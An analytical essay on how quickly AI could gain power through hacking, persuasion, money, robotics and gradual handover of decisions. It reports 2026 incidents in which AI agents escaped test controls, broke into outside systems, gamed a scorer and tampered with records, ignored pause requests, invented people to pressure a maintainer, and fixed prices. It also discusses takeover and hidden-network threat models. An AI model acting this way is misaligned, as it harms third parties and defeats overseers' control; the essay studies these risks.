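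Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole system was safe. When they did see a problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable fix was to put one agent in charge of safety, with permission to change anyone's code, and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

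The result shows that how a company organises its agents can change what they do as much as which model it uses. It doesn't show that teams are less capable, because the software that missed more cases also saved more money. Once a company finds a structure that works, it can use it for every team at once, whereas a human organisation would have to retrain thousands of managers.

If agents that work for different people each look after only their own user, they may compete for the same resources and leave everyone worse off. This possibility is a reason not to treat millions of such agents as a single force.

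Agents given separate assignments may still work together, however. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation set up a makeshift message board and coordinated a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face.

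## How fast AI can gain power through computers, persuasion and money

Breaking into computers, persuading people and getting money are probably the fastest ways for AI to turn capability into power. An agent that breaks into a company's computers, for example, can read files and run programs against the owner's wishes. None of these methods needs a new factory, because the servers, phones and bank accounts already exist and are connected. AI can also repeat its attempts faster than people can.

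An AI can break into a system even if most of its attempts fail, because it can make so many. In one 2026 incident, a research model at Anthropic scanned about 9,000 systems while looking for one it could enter. If each of 9,000 attempts had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one would work would be about 59%. At 1 in 1,000, it would be above 99.9%. A person who spent an hour on each system would need more than four working years to try them all.

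### What AI agents broke into in 2026

The largest known case is the July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents taking a test of their hacking skills got onto the internet despite OpenAI's controls, and were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. A day later they had administrator-level control in several groups of servers. They obtained some private data and login credentials, and by 19 July they controlled a cluster of OpenAI's own research machines. An investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the improvised message board joined the attack, according to Greenblatt's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

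Other cases involved a single agent. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that attacked real organisations during exercises. The company had told the models that the exercises were simulated and offline, but a configuration mistake left the models connected to the internet. Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that stayed online for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one at a security company,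 and the model used that company's credentials to continue its attack. These attacks used basic techniques, whereas the Hugging Face agents also found previously unknown weaknesses. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

AISI ran a security exercise 122 times with seven models and found that agents had acted against real people or organisations in 10 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project but failed because a human maintainer refused to approve it. AISI found no resulting harm.

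All of these models had weaker safeguards than their public versions. The incidents are therefore good evidence of what current AI can reach when little prevents it, but not of how often the public versions would do the same.

### What the agents were trying to do

Investigators found no sign that any of these agents was planning to take power. The Hugging Face agents were trying to cheat on a test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already got the right answers by cheating, but their reasoning showed that they expected the automatic scorer to reject those answers. According to Greenblatt, the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. The agents had misunderstood the scorer, and the attack didn't improve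 their scores.

OpenAI reports that some agents pursuing a narrow goal stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access, information and credentials that might help the group. This fits the argument that almost any goal gives a system some reason to acquire power-to. But the agents were far from united. They got in each other's way, and some ignored requests to pause.

In July, Anthropic called its own incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. But after a longer analysis, it concluded in September that the models had behaved recklessly and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. AISI found mixed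 evidence about whether the agents in its own test believed they were in a fictional scenario.

Newer models do not consistently behave better. In Anthropic's simulation of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two later Claude models. But AISI found in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

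These results matter for how fast AI could gain power, because an AI system could gain a good deal of access without any ambition to rule. Reassuringly, Anthropic's models never tried to hide what they had done, and Greenblatt reports that the OpenAI agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, though they did try to fool the scorer and tamper with records of their cheating. A system that wanted to keep its access would presumably be harder to detect.

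### How long people took to notice

| Incident | Break-in began | Developer or tester noticed | Affected party noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | 13–16 July, with its own monitoring |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 11 September, from OpenAI's email |
| Anthropic, first three | April or later | 24 July | From 27 July, when Anthropic got in touch |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | When Anthropic got in touch |
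| AISI test | 25 July | 28 July | During the test, when a maintainer rejected the code |

The agents did their work in hours or days, while people often took weeks or months to notice. Each of Anthropic's runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the January run went unnoticed for about seven months. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July had detected the intrusion.

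Part of the reason is the amount of activity to check. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, and OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. But some delays had nothing to do with volume. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board, yet the leaders who responded to a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant it was. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August but took another four weeks to email the Australian agency responsible. The email sat unread for about a day and a half, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard.

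AISI did much better. Its security team noticed unusual traffic within three days of the first unauthorised action and had stopped every run within about an hour. AISI calls even this too slow, because general security monitoring caught the problem after the fact and nobody was watching the exercise live. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. If that holds up in practice, the long delays of 2026 may reflect missing precautions more than a lasting advantage for AI.

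### Cyber capability and the defenders' reply

In May 2026, AISI reported that the length of cybersecurity tasks that leading models can complete on their own was doubling every few months. The doubling had sped up, and the newest models were above the earlier trend. By then, GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish.

The trend comes from a narrow set of tasks, and AISI found that raising the testers' limit on computing changes both how capable the models look and how fast they seem to be improving. Break-ins at well-defended organisations may not be getting easier at the same rate.

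AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, perform about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. Safeguards on a company's own service therefore delay other people's access to similar abilities for only a limited time.

The usual reply is that defenders have AI too. Chan and colleagues think that threats and protections could both move at AI speed in largely digital fields, and Hugging Face's response to the attack supports this. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI helped detect the attack by sorting through security alerts. AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days.

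Defenders have some advantages too. They can examine their systems before anyone attacks, as AISI did when it used leading models to look for configuration mistakes on its research platform. They also know how the systems are supposed to behave, which makes odd activity easier to spot.

But the Hugging Face case also shows a weakness in the reply. The company first asked commercial models for help, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face had to use an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. Its attackers included an unreleased OpenAI model running with reduced safeguards. Defenders who depend on open-weight models may be several months behind the most capable attacker.

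The other weakness of AI defence is that it has to reach every organisation. AI may find and fix a fault in minutes, but a small hospital still needs someone to install the fix. If 99% of 9,000 organisations install it promptly, 90 remain vulnerable, and an attacker who only wants servers may not care which ones. AI defence therefore looks more promising for protecting a particular company or target, such as a power grid, than for keeping an AI system from gaining any foothold.

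### Persuasion

Persuasion lets AI act through people who already have power. A persuaded voter, donor or official can do things that an AI system cannot, such as vote, donate or sign an order.

How far a chatbot can shift someone's opinion probably depends a lot on how much of their attention it gets. Suppose a chatbot secretly argues against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject comes up. Someone who has 100 conversations with it in eight weeks might mention the policy in three of them. That gives the chatbot three chances to argue, each in the middle of an answer about something else. It also has to hold back, since pushing hard would reveal what it is doing.

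In an open conversation about the policy, the chatbot can make its best case and respond to the person's objections. One such conversation could plausibly persuade someone more than eight weeks of covert argument. Even an AI system that argued better than any human expert might do little to persuade people who were thinking about something else.

Machine speed helps only so much with persuasion, because more computing doesn't make people listen faster. A canvasser who has 20 conversations a day would need almost 14 years to speak to 100,000 people. Ten thousand copies of an AI system could hold 100,000 twenty-minute conversations in under three and a half hours, but only if that many people agreed to talk.

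Even a small effect could matter if it reached enough people. If a chatbot with 100 million users persuaded 1% of them to change sides, that would be a million people, enough to decide a close referendum. The company that runs the chatbot would be better placed to try this than a misaligned AI system, because it can give every copy the same instruction. But rivals could use AI to argue the other side, and a shift in opinion on one policy may not change anyone's vote.

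An AI system might need to persuade only a few well-placed people. Chan and colleagues warn that people with privileged or secret access to the best AI could use it to target key decision-makers. Karnofsky suggests in a Cold Takes post that AI systems could win over political leaders or company heads by deceiving or threatening them, or by honestly promising to treat them better once AI is in charge.

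There is little evidence on persuasion of that kind. In one real example, the AISI incident, the agent researched the maintainers of the software project and invented several people to press for approval of its code, but the maintainer still refused. A sceptical expert checking for harmful code is probably much harder to persuade than someone chatting about politics, and the agent was asking for a risky action rather than an opinion. One failure doesn't show that such attempts will keep failing, and AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

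### Money

AI companies earn billions of dollars a year from their models, but the models gain no power from that money because the companies own it and their managers decide how to spend it. An AI agent with a company card has slightly more control, though the company can cancel the card. An AI system would really control money only if it could decide how to spend it and nobody else could easily stop it.

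The best evidence from 2026 is of a model, Mythos 5, that couldn't pay for a phone number it needed to register an email address during its attack. It looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use credentials for online payment services, but failed each time. It then found a free way to continue. Mythos 5 was able to get into a security company's systems, but its skill with computers did not translate directly into money, though I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine might find money easy to get.

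That was a single attempt by a model trying to get a small sum for an immediate purpose, so it is weak evidence of what a system could do if it set out to build up funds. It does show that checks on identity and responsibility tend to be the obstacle. Banks open accounts for people and companies and check who is applying, and anyone selling something valuable wants to know whom to hold responsible. An AI system can get around these checks most easily with a human partner, so its access to money depends partly on its ability to persuade people.

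Making money honestly would also take time. An AI system that started with $1,000 and doubled its money every month would have about $1 million after ten months and $1 billion after twenty, which would be an extraordinary record for any investor. Large trades move prices against the trader, so the later doublings would be harder. Stealing is quicker, but the victim has a reason to look for the money as soon as it disappears.

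Karnofsky expects these limits to matter less when there are many AI systems with the skills of highly paid people. Such systems could trade, invent things and sell their work until their "virtual economy" was at least as large as the human one. His argument is about what could happen if the AI systems kept the proceeds. If people still owned the accounts, the same growth would make the owners rich, and the AI systems would have only as much control as the owners gave them.

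How an agent handles money becomes important if its owner gives it a lot of control. Anthropic notes that when Claude Fable 5 ran a business in a test, it agreed to fix prices with competitors and made excuses for it, although it had earlier described price-fixing as unethical. In such a case, the owner would still own the money, but the agent would be using it in ways the owner hadn't chosen.

AI systems may also be able to gain resources without money. An AI system could break into servers to get computing, which is one of the things it would most want to buy. The Hugging Face agents pooled the computing that OpenAI had assigned to their separate tests and also gained control of other machines. In 2026, AI systems came closer to controlling their own resources by breaking into computers than by earning money.

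### What would remain after people noticed

Most of the power gained in these incidents disappeared soon after people found out. Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. The public software repository's security systems removed Mythos 5's package after about an hour. OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. The agents had reached outside systems, but the models still ran on their developers' chips, so ending the tests stopped them.

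A response can fail if people don't understand what they have found. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected system, which also erased the message board. OpenAI had not yet realised that the agents were using the board to coordinate. By 8 July, the day OpenAI finished rebuilding, agents were back on the internet and had set up a new board. The attack on Hugging Face began three days later.

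Some of an AI's gains would outlast its shutdown. Nobody can make private data secret again once an attacker has copied it, and an official may still hold a view that an AI persuaded them to adopt. In the AISI test, one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so ending a single run did not undo all of its work. A bank can freeze money in an account, but it may not be able to recover money already spent on something in another person's name.

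In Karnofsky's scenario, human allies rent servers for AI systems. These operations would officially be ordinary human businesses, so the authorities might not recognise the danger until the AI systems were strong enough that people hesitated to attack them. Chan and colleagues also warn that more capable systems might form lasting networks outside their developers' machines, and that these networks would be hard to contain.

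Nothing like this has happened in the known incidents. Anthropic says that none of the models in its first three cases tried to copy itself elsewhere, and OpenAI found no sign that the Medicare agent had kept its access. A hidden group would need a lot of hardware. If a model needs 10^14 operations a second and chips achieve 20% of their rated speed, one H100 can run about two copies. A group of 10,000 agents, the number that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, would then need about 5,000 H100s. Either someone would have to pay for those chips, or their use would have to go unnoticed.

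A smaller group would be easier to hide, and more efficient software would let it run on fewer chips. But the group would have less computing power to stay ahead of the people and AI systems searching for it. How long it survived would depend heavily on whether it had found human allies before the search began, since allies could replace servers as investigators shut them down.

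## How fast AI can gain power in the physical world

An AI system that has broken into thousands of servers still depends on people to keep them running. Technicians replace failed parts, engineers operate the power stations, and factory workers make the next generation of chips. This dependence gives people bargaining power until machines can do the work. Industrial output also determines how many drones and shells an army has, so whoever controls a fast-growing industrial base can gain power over everyone else.

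### What AI would need to survive without people

Cotra proposes "self-sufficient AI" as a milestone, meaning a population of AI systems with its own chips, power supply and robots that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every person died. An AI system that killed everyone before reaching this point would also doom itself. But AI could still take over earlier if people did the physical work under its control.

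Robots would first have to maintain the existing power stations, data centres and chips. More efficient software might let the AI population grow for a while on the same hardware. After that, robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, print circuits on the wafers with lithography machines, and build data centres and power stations for the finished chips. They would also have to make more robots. Each of these steps has its own suppliers, so it is hard to say where the AI industry ends and the rest of the economy begins.

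Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not will within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. Lee once visited a company whose delivery robots worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but its robots still hadn't done so.

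Lee also doubts that AI systems would have enough knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much of the knowledge is in the heads of people who look after one particular machine. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work because automating it is profitable, and that more capable systems could learn an unfamiliar job by trial and error. Cotra's reply is stronger for chip factories, where the profits are large, than for the thousands of small companies that supply them.

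The number of people AI still needs may matter more than the date when it needs none. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. If that number fell to a few thousand, an AI system might find enough volunteers or coerce enough workers to do without everyone else. Lee doubts that the number could fall that low while robots still need any help, because the remaining jobs are scattered. A robot may do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody has to be there to do the rest.

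### Faster invention, and industry that builds more industry

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes two accelerations that could follow once AI can replace human researchers. In a "technology explosion", AI systems do enough research to produce a century of technological progress in a decade. In an "industrial explosion", AI and robots replace human labour in production, so factories can make parts for more factories without needing more human workers.

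The argument for the technology explosion starts from the slow growth of human research effort, which is less than 5% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of progress into ten years would take about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade, after allowing for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it matches human effort, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. Even after they allow another factor of ten because experiments and equipment slow research down, this is far more effort than needed. But that allowance assumes that extra thinking can make up for scarce laboratories. If it can't, just as pessimists think it can't make up for scarce compute in AI experiments, the surplus effort would do little to speed up progress.

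MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate from current rates of building factories and robots that output in an industrial explosion could double every few years or even every few months. Judging by living things that copy themselves, doubling within days or weeks seems possible in principle. They expect a gradual start, because people would have to help build the first capable robots.

Small differences in doubling time become very large over a decade:

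| Capacity doubles every | Growth after 5 years | Growth after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
| 1 year | 32 times | 1,000 times |
| 20 months | 8 times | 64 times |
| 3 years | 3 times | 10 times |

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) makes a more detailed estimate from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The tables show, for instance, how much electricity and machinery an aluminium smelter needs. Binder calculates that if robots supplied the labour and all spare output went into expansion, the whole system could double in size roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If half the output went to people instead, it would double every 20 months.

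The economy grows much more slowly today because extra factories would have no one to staff them. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Binder's calculation uses production methods from 2017, so it doesn't depend on new inventions. Even if one task in 20 could not be automated, people could move to it from the other 19, so production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short.

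Growth would be slower in the first years because the economy has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. In Binder's simulation, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. If it doubled every year, it would grow 64-fold in those six years. Even so, a country that started two years before its rival would have four times the rival's output once both were doubling every year. The leading country's rulers would hold the resulting power as long as they controlled the machines.

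Binder's timeline begins when AI can do all human cognitive work at a competitive cost, and he argues that such a system could also operate robots. Remote-controlled machines have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s and now perform surgery, so for many jobs, robots lack only the operator's skill. How soon an industrial explosion could start depends largely on how close AI is to having that skill.

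### What robots could do by late 2026

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot called Apollo 2 took metal brackets from loose bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96% of the time. In 宋's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026), the chief executive of Apptronik, the robot's maker, said the model needed only a few weeks of extra training and did only slightly worse on the real line than before.

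DeepMind called the trial a proof of concept and didn't disclose how long it lasted, how many attempts the robot made or how fast it worked. At a 96% success rate, a robot that handled 1,000 brackets a day would leave 40 mistakes for someone to fix, the kind of leftover work that Lee expects to keep people in factories.

Robots are less reliable at tasks that need finer control. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives DeepMind's figures for the previous model, which came out in July. It succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, 46% of attempts to pick objects up from the floor, and 36% of attempts to screw a bulb in. DeepMind says the new model raised success rates by 30% to 100%, depending on the task, across more than 200 tasks. Even if the 36% rate for screwing in a bulb doubled, 28% of attempts would still fail.

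General language models can also operate robots. Anthropic found that newer models are substantially better at turning what they see into suitable actions, but that performance depends heavily on how the model connects to the robot. Language models mostly fail when they control each joint directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a separate controller that handles the movement. This arrangement could speed up AI's progress in the physical world, because each improvement in a language model's planning would carry over to robots that already have a good controller.

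Cotra and Lee disagree about whether robots are limited more by their AI or by their bodies. Lee emphasizes bodies, pointing to the human hand's many touch sensors and precise movements. But in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of difficult tasks says he "wildly underestimated" robots with cameras and simple grippers. He had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, but robots without one learned both tasks from more video demonstrations. This supports Cotra's view that AI is the main obstacle, at least for household tasks, though it doesn't show how long the robots' bodies last.

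A robot's durability determines whether it is worth buying. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. Lee imagines a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week. At Binder's rate, that robot would save about $5,000 in wages between breakdowns, so it would be worth owning only if each repair cost much less than that.

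### How fast robot production can grow

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) reports that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. They also made 81,000 four-legged robots, 570,000 robotic arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners. Humanoid production was doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Production of robotic arms, the most established kind of industrial robot, was doubling only every eight years.

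If robots could do most manual work, demand for them would be almost unlimited, but building the factories to make them would still take time. A robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant in the West takes six to ten months.

The scarcest components are precision gearboxes, which let a small motor move a heavy limb. Even if robot makers bought the world's entire output, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Growing at the current pace, production would reach that limit in about two and a half years. Gearbox makers can expand, because making gearboxes doesn't require clean rooms or the precision of chipmaking.

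Denain and Rivière estimate that if demand for humanoid robots surged at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Ten million robots working around the clock at human speed would do the work of about 42 million people on 40-hour weeks. That is less than 1% of the world's working-age population, but production at that rate would add as many again each year.

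Binder's simulation projects faster growth, with tens of millions of robots within a few years. This may be partly because Denain and Rivière assume ordinary human managers and workers, and leave out robots that help build robots. They expect robots building robots to matter only after the first few waves of production. It could make production in later years grow much faster than they estimate, without much shortening the wait for the first factories.

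### Chips and electricity

Chip factories take longer to build than robot factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. On the same schedule, a factory started in December 2026 would not reach volume production until mid-2030. AI might shorten this by planning the work better or helping new staff solve problems, but the factory would still need specialised machines, whose makers would also have to expand.

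In the debate with Lee, Cotra says AI companies are already straining TSMC, which isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand Cotra expects within a year or two. Cotra thinks this will give companies a strong reason to automate the work that limits chip production. Lee doubts automation would help much, because the routine tasks in chip factories are probably automated already, and the remaining workers are there partly to fix machines that go wrong, which takes very specific knowledge.

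Electricity supply also grows slowly. Binder's four-year doubling time for it assumes that AI can already do human work and that investors are spending heavily on expansion. Power stations make up a large part of the economy's equipment, so doubling them takes a lot of steel, machinery and construction work that other industries also want. An AI industry that uses a small share of the world's electricity could grow faster than the supply for a while by outbidding other users for power.

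Chip factories and power supplies are therefore probably slower to expand than robot assembly. This would limit how fast an AI population could grow, but it could survive without growing by using existing chips and power stations, as long as robots could repair them and eventually replace what wore out. In that case, the skill and reliability of robots might matter more than how fast anyone could build a factory.

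### How experiments limit the speed of invention

Building more of an existing machine takes factories, but inventing a new one usually takes experiments as well. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, argues that experiments limit even a superintelligent inventor. Luuk therefore disputes the claim that AI could invent decisive new physical technology within minutes to weeks. A chemist, for example, may need weeks to make a new molecule and months to test whether it is toxic, however clever the idea behind it.

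Luuk simulates a searcher that tests one idea at a time. Intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the best available idea. Otherwise it picks at random, and a random pick works with probability r. The chance that the next test succeeds is

β + (1 − β) × r

An ordinary searcher has β = 0.1 and a superintelligent one has β = 0.9. If half of all ideas work, their chances are 55% and 95%, so superintelligence makes the search only about 1.7 times as fast. If almost no ideas work, the speedup approaches 0.9/0.1, or 9 times. Greater intelligence saves a lot of time only when there are many bad ideas to avoid.

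The table shows the average time each searcher took in four of Luuk's simulations. A quick test takes 1 unit of time and a slow, physical one takes 100.

| Type of search | Ordinary searcher | Superintelligent searcher | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, quick tests | 22 | 12 | 1.8 times |
| Hard, quick tests | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Hard, slow tests | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Hard, slow tests, compulsory approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

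The 1.8-fold speed-up comes from the easiest case, in which the searcher already knows 70% of what there is to know and the simulation adds no useless ideas. It isn't an estimate of how much superintelligence would speed up physical science. In the hard physical case, the speed-up is 8.9-fold, but the superintelligent searcher still takes about 93 times as long as it does with quick tests. Luuk concludes that a large advantage in intelligence doesn't necessarily lead to rapid progress.

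How long the search takes depends on how long each slow test takes. If a slow test takes a week, the superintelligent searcher finishes in about 10 weeks and the ordinary one in 88. If it takes a year, the searchers finish in about 10 and 88 years, respectively. This result counts against a technological revolution within days, but doing 88 years of searching in 10 is close to MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of progress in a decade.

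The ninefold ceiling also follows from the values chosen for β. Nobody has measured β for human scientists. If it were 0.009, another value Luuk tries, the speed-up in the physical case would be 55-fold. Luuk presents the simulation as an illustration of the argument, not as a model of real AI systems.

Three other assumptions make experiments a bigger obstacle than they might be in practice. The first is that each test settles only one idea, although a good experiment can settle several. The second is that tests never get faster, although Luuk grants that better instruments could speed up later ones. The third is that the searcher runs one test at a time. Luuk argues that parallel experiments produce more results but often can't shorten the wait for a crucial one, especially when each experiment depends on the last.

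An invented example shows how much parallel experiments could help. Suppose a project has ten steps, each with 20 candidate ideas, of which one works. Each test takes a week. A single laboratory trying ideas at random would need about two years. Twenty laboratories testing all the candidates at once would finish in ten weeks. An AI system that always picked the right idea would also need ten weeks, but with only one laboratory. To finish sooner, it would have to skip steps or shorten the tests.

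MacAskill and Moorhouse expect simulation to replace many physical experiments in fields such as materials science and biochemistry, and AI to find new results in existing data. They also argue that if experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth doing the equivalent of millions of years of human research to design the most useful ones. But simulation relies on existing knowledge, so it would help least with phenomena that nobody has measured. Someone would also have to check important results in the real world before relying on them.

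They also reply that overall progress could be very fast even if some fields stood still, because mathematics and computer science need few physical experiments. This reply is weaker for physical power because, as Luuk notes, a theorem gives no control over the physical world until somebody builds something with it.

Experiments would delay new weapons and materials much more than they would delay mass production of existing ones. An army that wants more drones of a known design needs factories and parts, but drone makers in Ukraine have already expanded production without large purpose-built plants. Denain and Rivière think the world could be making 100 to 200 million drones a year by the end of 2030, after a surge in demand at the end of 2027.

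## How fast people hand over work and decisions

People could give AI systems power, without the systems having to break into servers or run factories. This could happen even if nobody wants AI to have power and the AI doesn't seek it. Suppose an insurer pays its staff $25 to assess each claim, and a rival's AI does it for $2. The rival can charge less and settle claims the same day. The first insurer's managers may distrust AI and still adopt it, because otherwise their customers will leave.

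Armies face similar pressure. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. A country that prefers to keep people in charge of every shot could still give that up because of what other countries do.

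Organizations without rivals face less pressure to hand work and decisions to AI. An insurer with thin profits may have only months to respond when its competitors do so, while a land registry can wait for years.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe this route in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that institutions have served people partly because they needed people's labour and consent, and that AI could remove that need in three areas:

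- **The economy.** Companies pay wages because they need workers, and what workers buy with those wages shapes what companies produce. If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose wages and much of their influence over production.
- **The state.** Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits, and uses AI to run its offices and army, has less reason to listen to its citizens.
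- **Culture.** Ideas used to need people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to die out. That limit weakens if AI systems produce most of what people read and watch.

The losses reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, which makes it harder for governments to protect workers. People also lose bargaining power. This can happen even if each AI system does exactly what its operator asked.

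### Would everyone lose power?

In a reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts that most people could lose power this way but doubts that everyone would. If AI does all the work, the income goes to the people who own the AI. They could have AI invest the money for them, and governments could tax it. Power would then pass to a small number of owners and officials, not to AI systems. Davidson guesses that this outcome, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, is about ten times more likely than all humans losing power to well-aligned AI.

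Kulveit and colleagues answer that owning something on paper doesn't guarantee control over it. British officials collect taxes in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how much they collect or how the government spends it. AI systems in a ministry might similarly serve the institution while the minister approves whatever they propose.

The comparison with kings only partly supports this. It shows that rulers can hold formal power without real power, but English kings noticed they were losing theirs. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him executed, and James II fled after an invasion that leading politicians had invited. Rulers who saw AI taking over their decisions might fight back too.

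Davidson also expects the few dozen people who lead the main governments and AI companies to be able to stop a harmful race, because so few people would need to agree and truthful AI advisers could warn them where the race was heading. In a discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's co-authors replies that even AI representatives loyal to their users might fail to solve such problems. In an arms race between small states, for example, skilled AI diplomats might negotiate an end to the race or compete to be the first to make a threat they can't take back. The co-author is unsure whether agreements get easier or harder to reach as everyone gets smarter.

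Davidson's most important objection about speed is that a gradual loss of power gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI's help. Gradual disempowerment also depends on AI staying slightly misaligned for years while millions of AI systems work on alignment. Davidson thinks these systems would probably either fix the problem or turn out to be sabotaging the work, which would be a more familiar danger.

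Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that these scenarios include feedback that speeds up the handover but leave out resistance, which would slow it down. People also respond to what they expect, so strikes or bans could begin before AI had taken many jobs, just as depositors can ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money because they expect it to fail. Some countries might stop the handover while others continued.

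*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community. This shows some resistance already, but it is weak evidence that people would refuse to delegate to AI, because they can oppose a data centre nearby and still use AI at work.

### From advice to nominal review

Delegation can be divided into three stages, which spread at different speeds.

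A doctor might ask an AI for a second opinion, or an official might ask it for a draft. Using AI for advice in this way can spread within months because it takes little more than an account, and the person remains responsible for the decision.

**AI acts under review.** An AI system prepares refunds, for example, and a clerk approves each one before the money goes out. Setting this up takes longer because each organisation has to connect the AI to its records and accounts, train its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes.

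**AI acts and review is nominal.** The clerk still clicks "approve" but no longer checks the work properly. This requires no new software, law or decision. It happens when the AI's output grows and the number of reviewers doesn't, so the stage that transfers the most control can be the fastest to arrive.

In an invented example, a reviewer works eight hours a day, the number of AI decisions to check doubles every year, and the AI's error rate falls by 40% a year.

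| Time since the start | Decisions to check each day | Time for each | Error rate | Errors each day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 12 minutes | 5% | 2 |
| 1 year | 80 | 6 minutes | 3% | 2.4 |
| 3 years | 320 | 90 seconds | 1.1% | 3.5 |
| 5 years | 1,280 | 23 seconds | 0.4% | 5 |

Over five years, the AI's error rate falls from one decision in 20 to about one in 260, but it makes so many more decisions that the number of errors per day rises. The reviewer has less time to find them and also less reason to look, because by then almost every careful check finds nothing.

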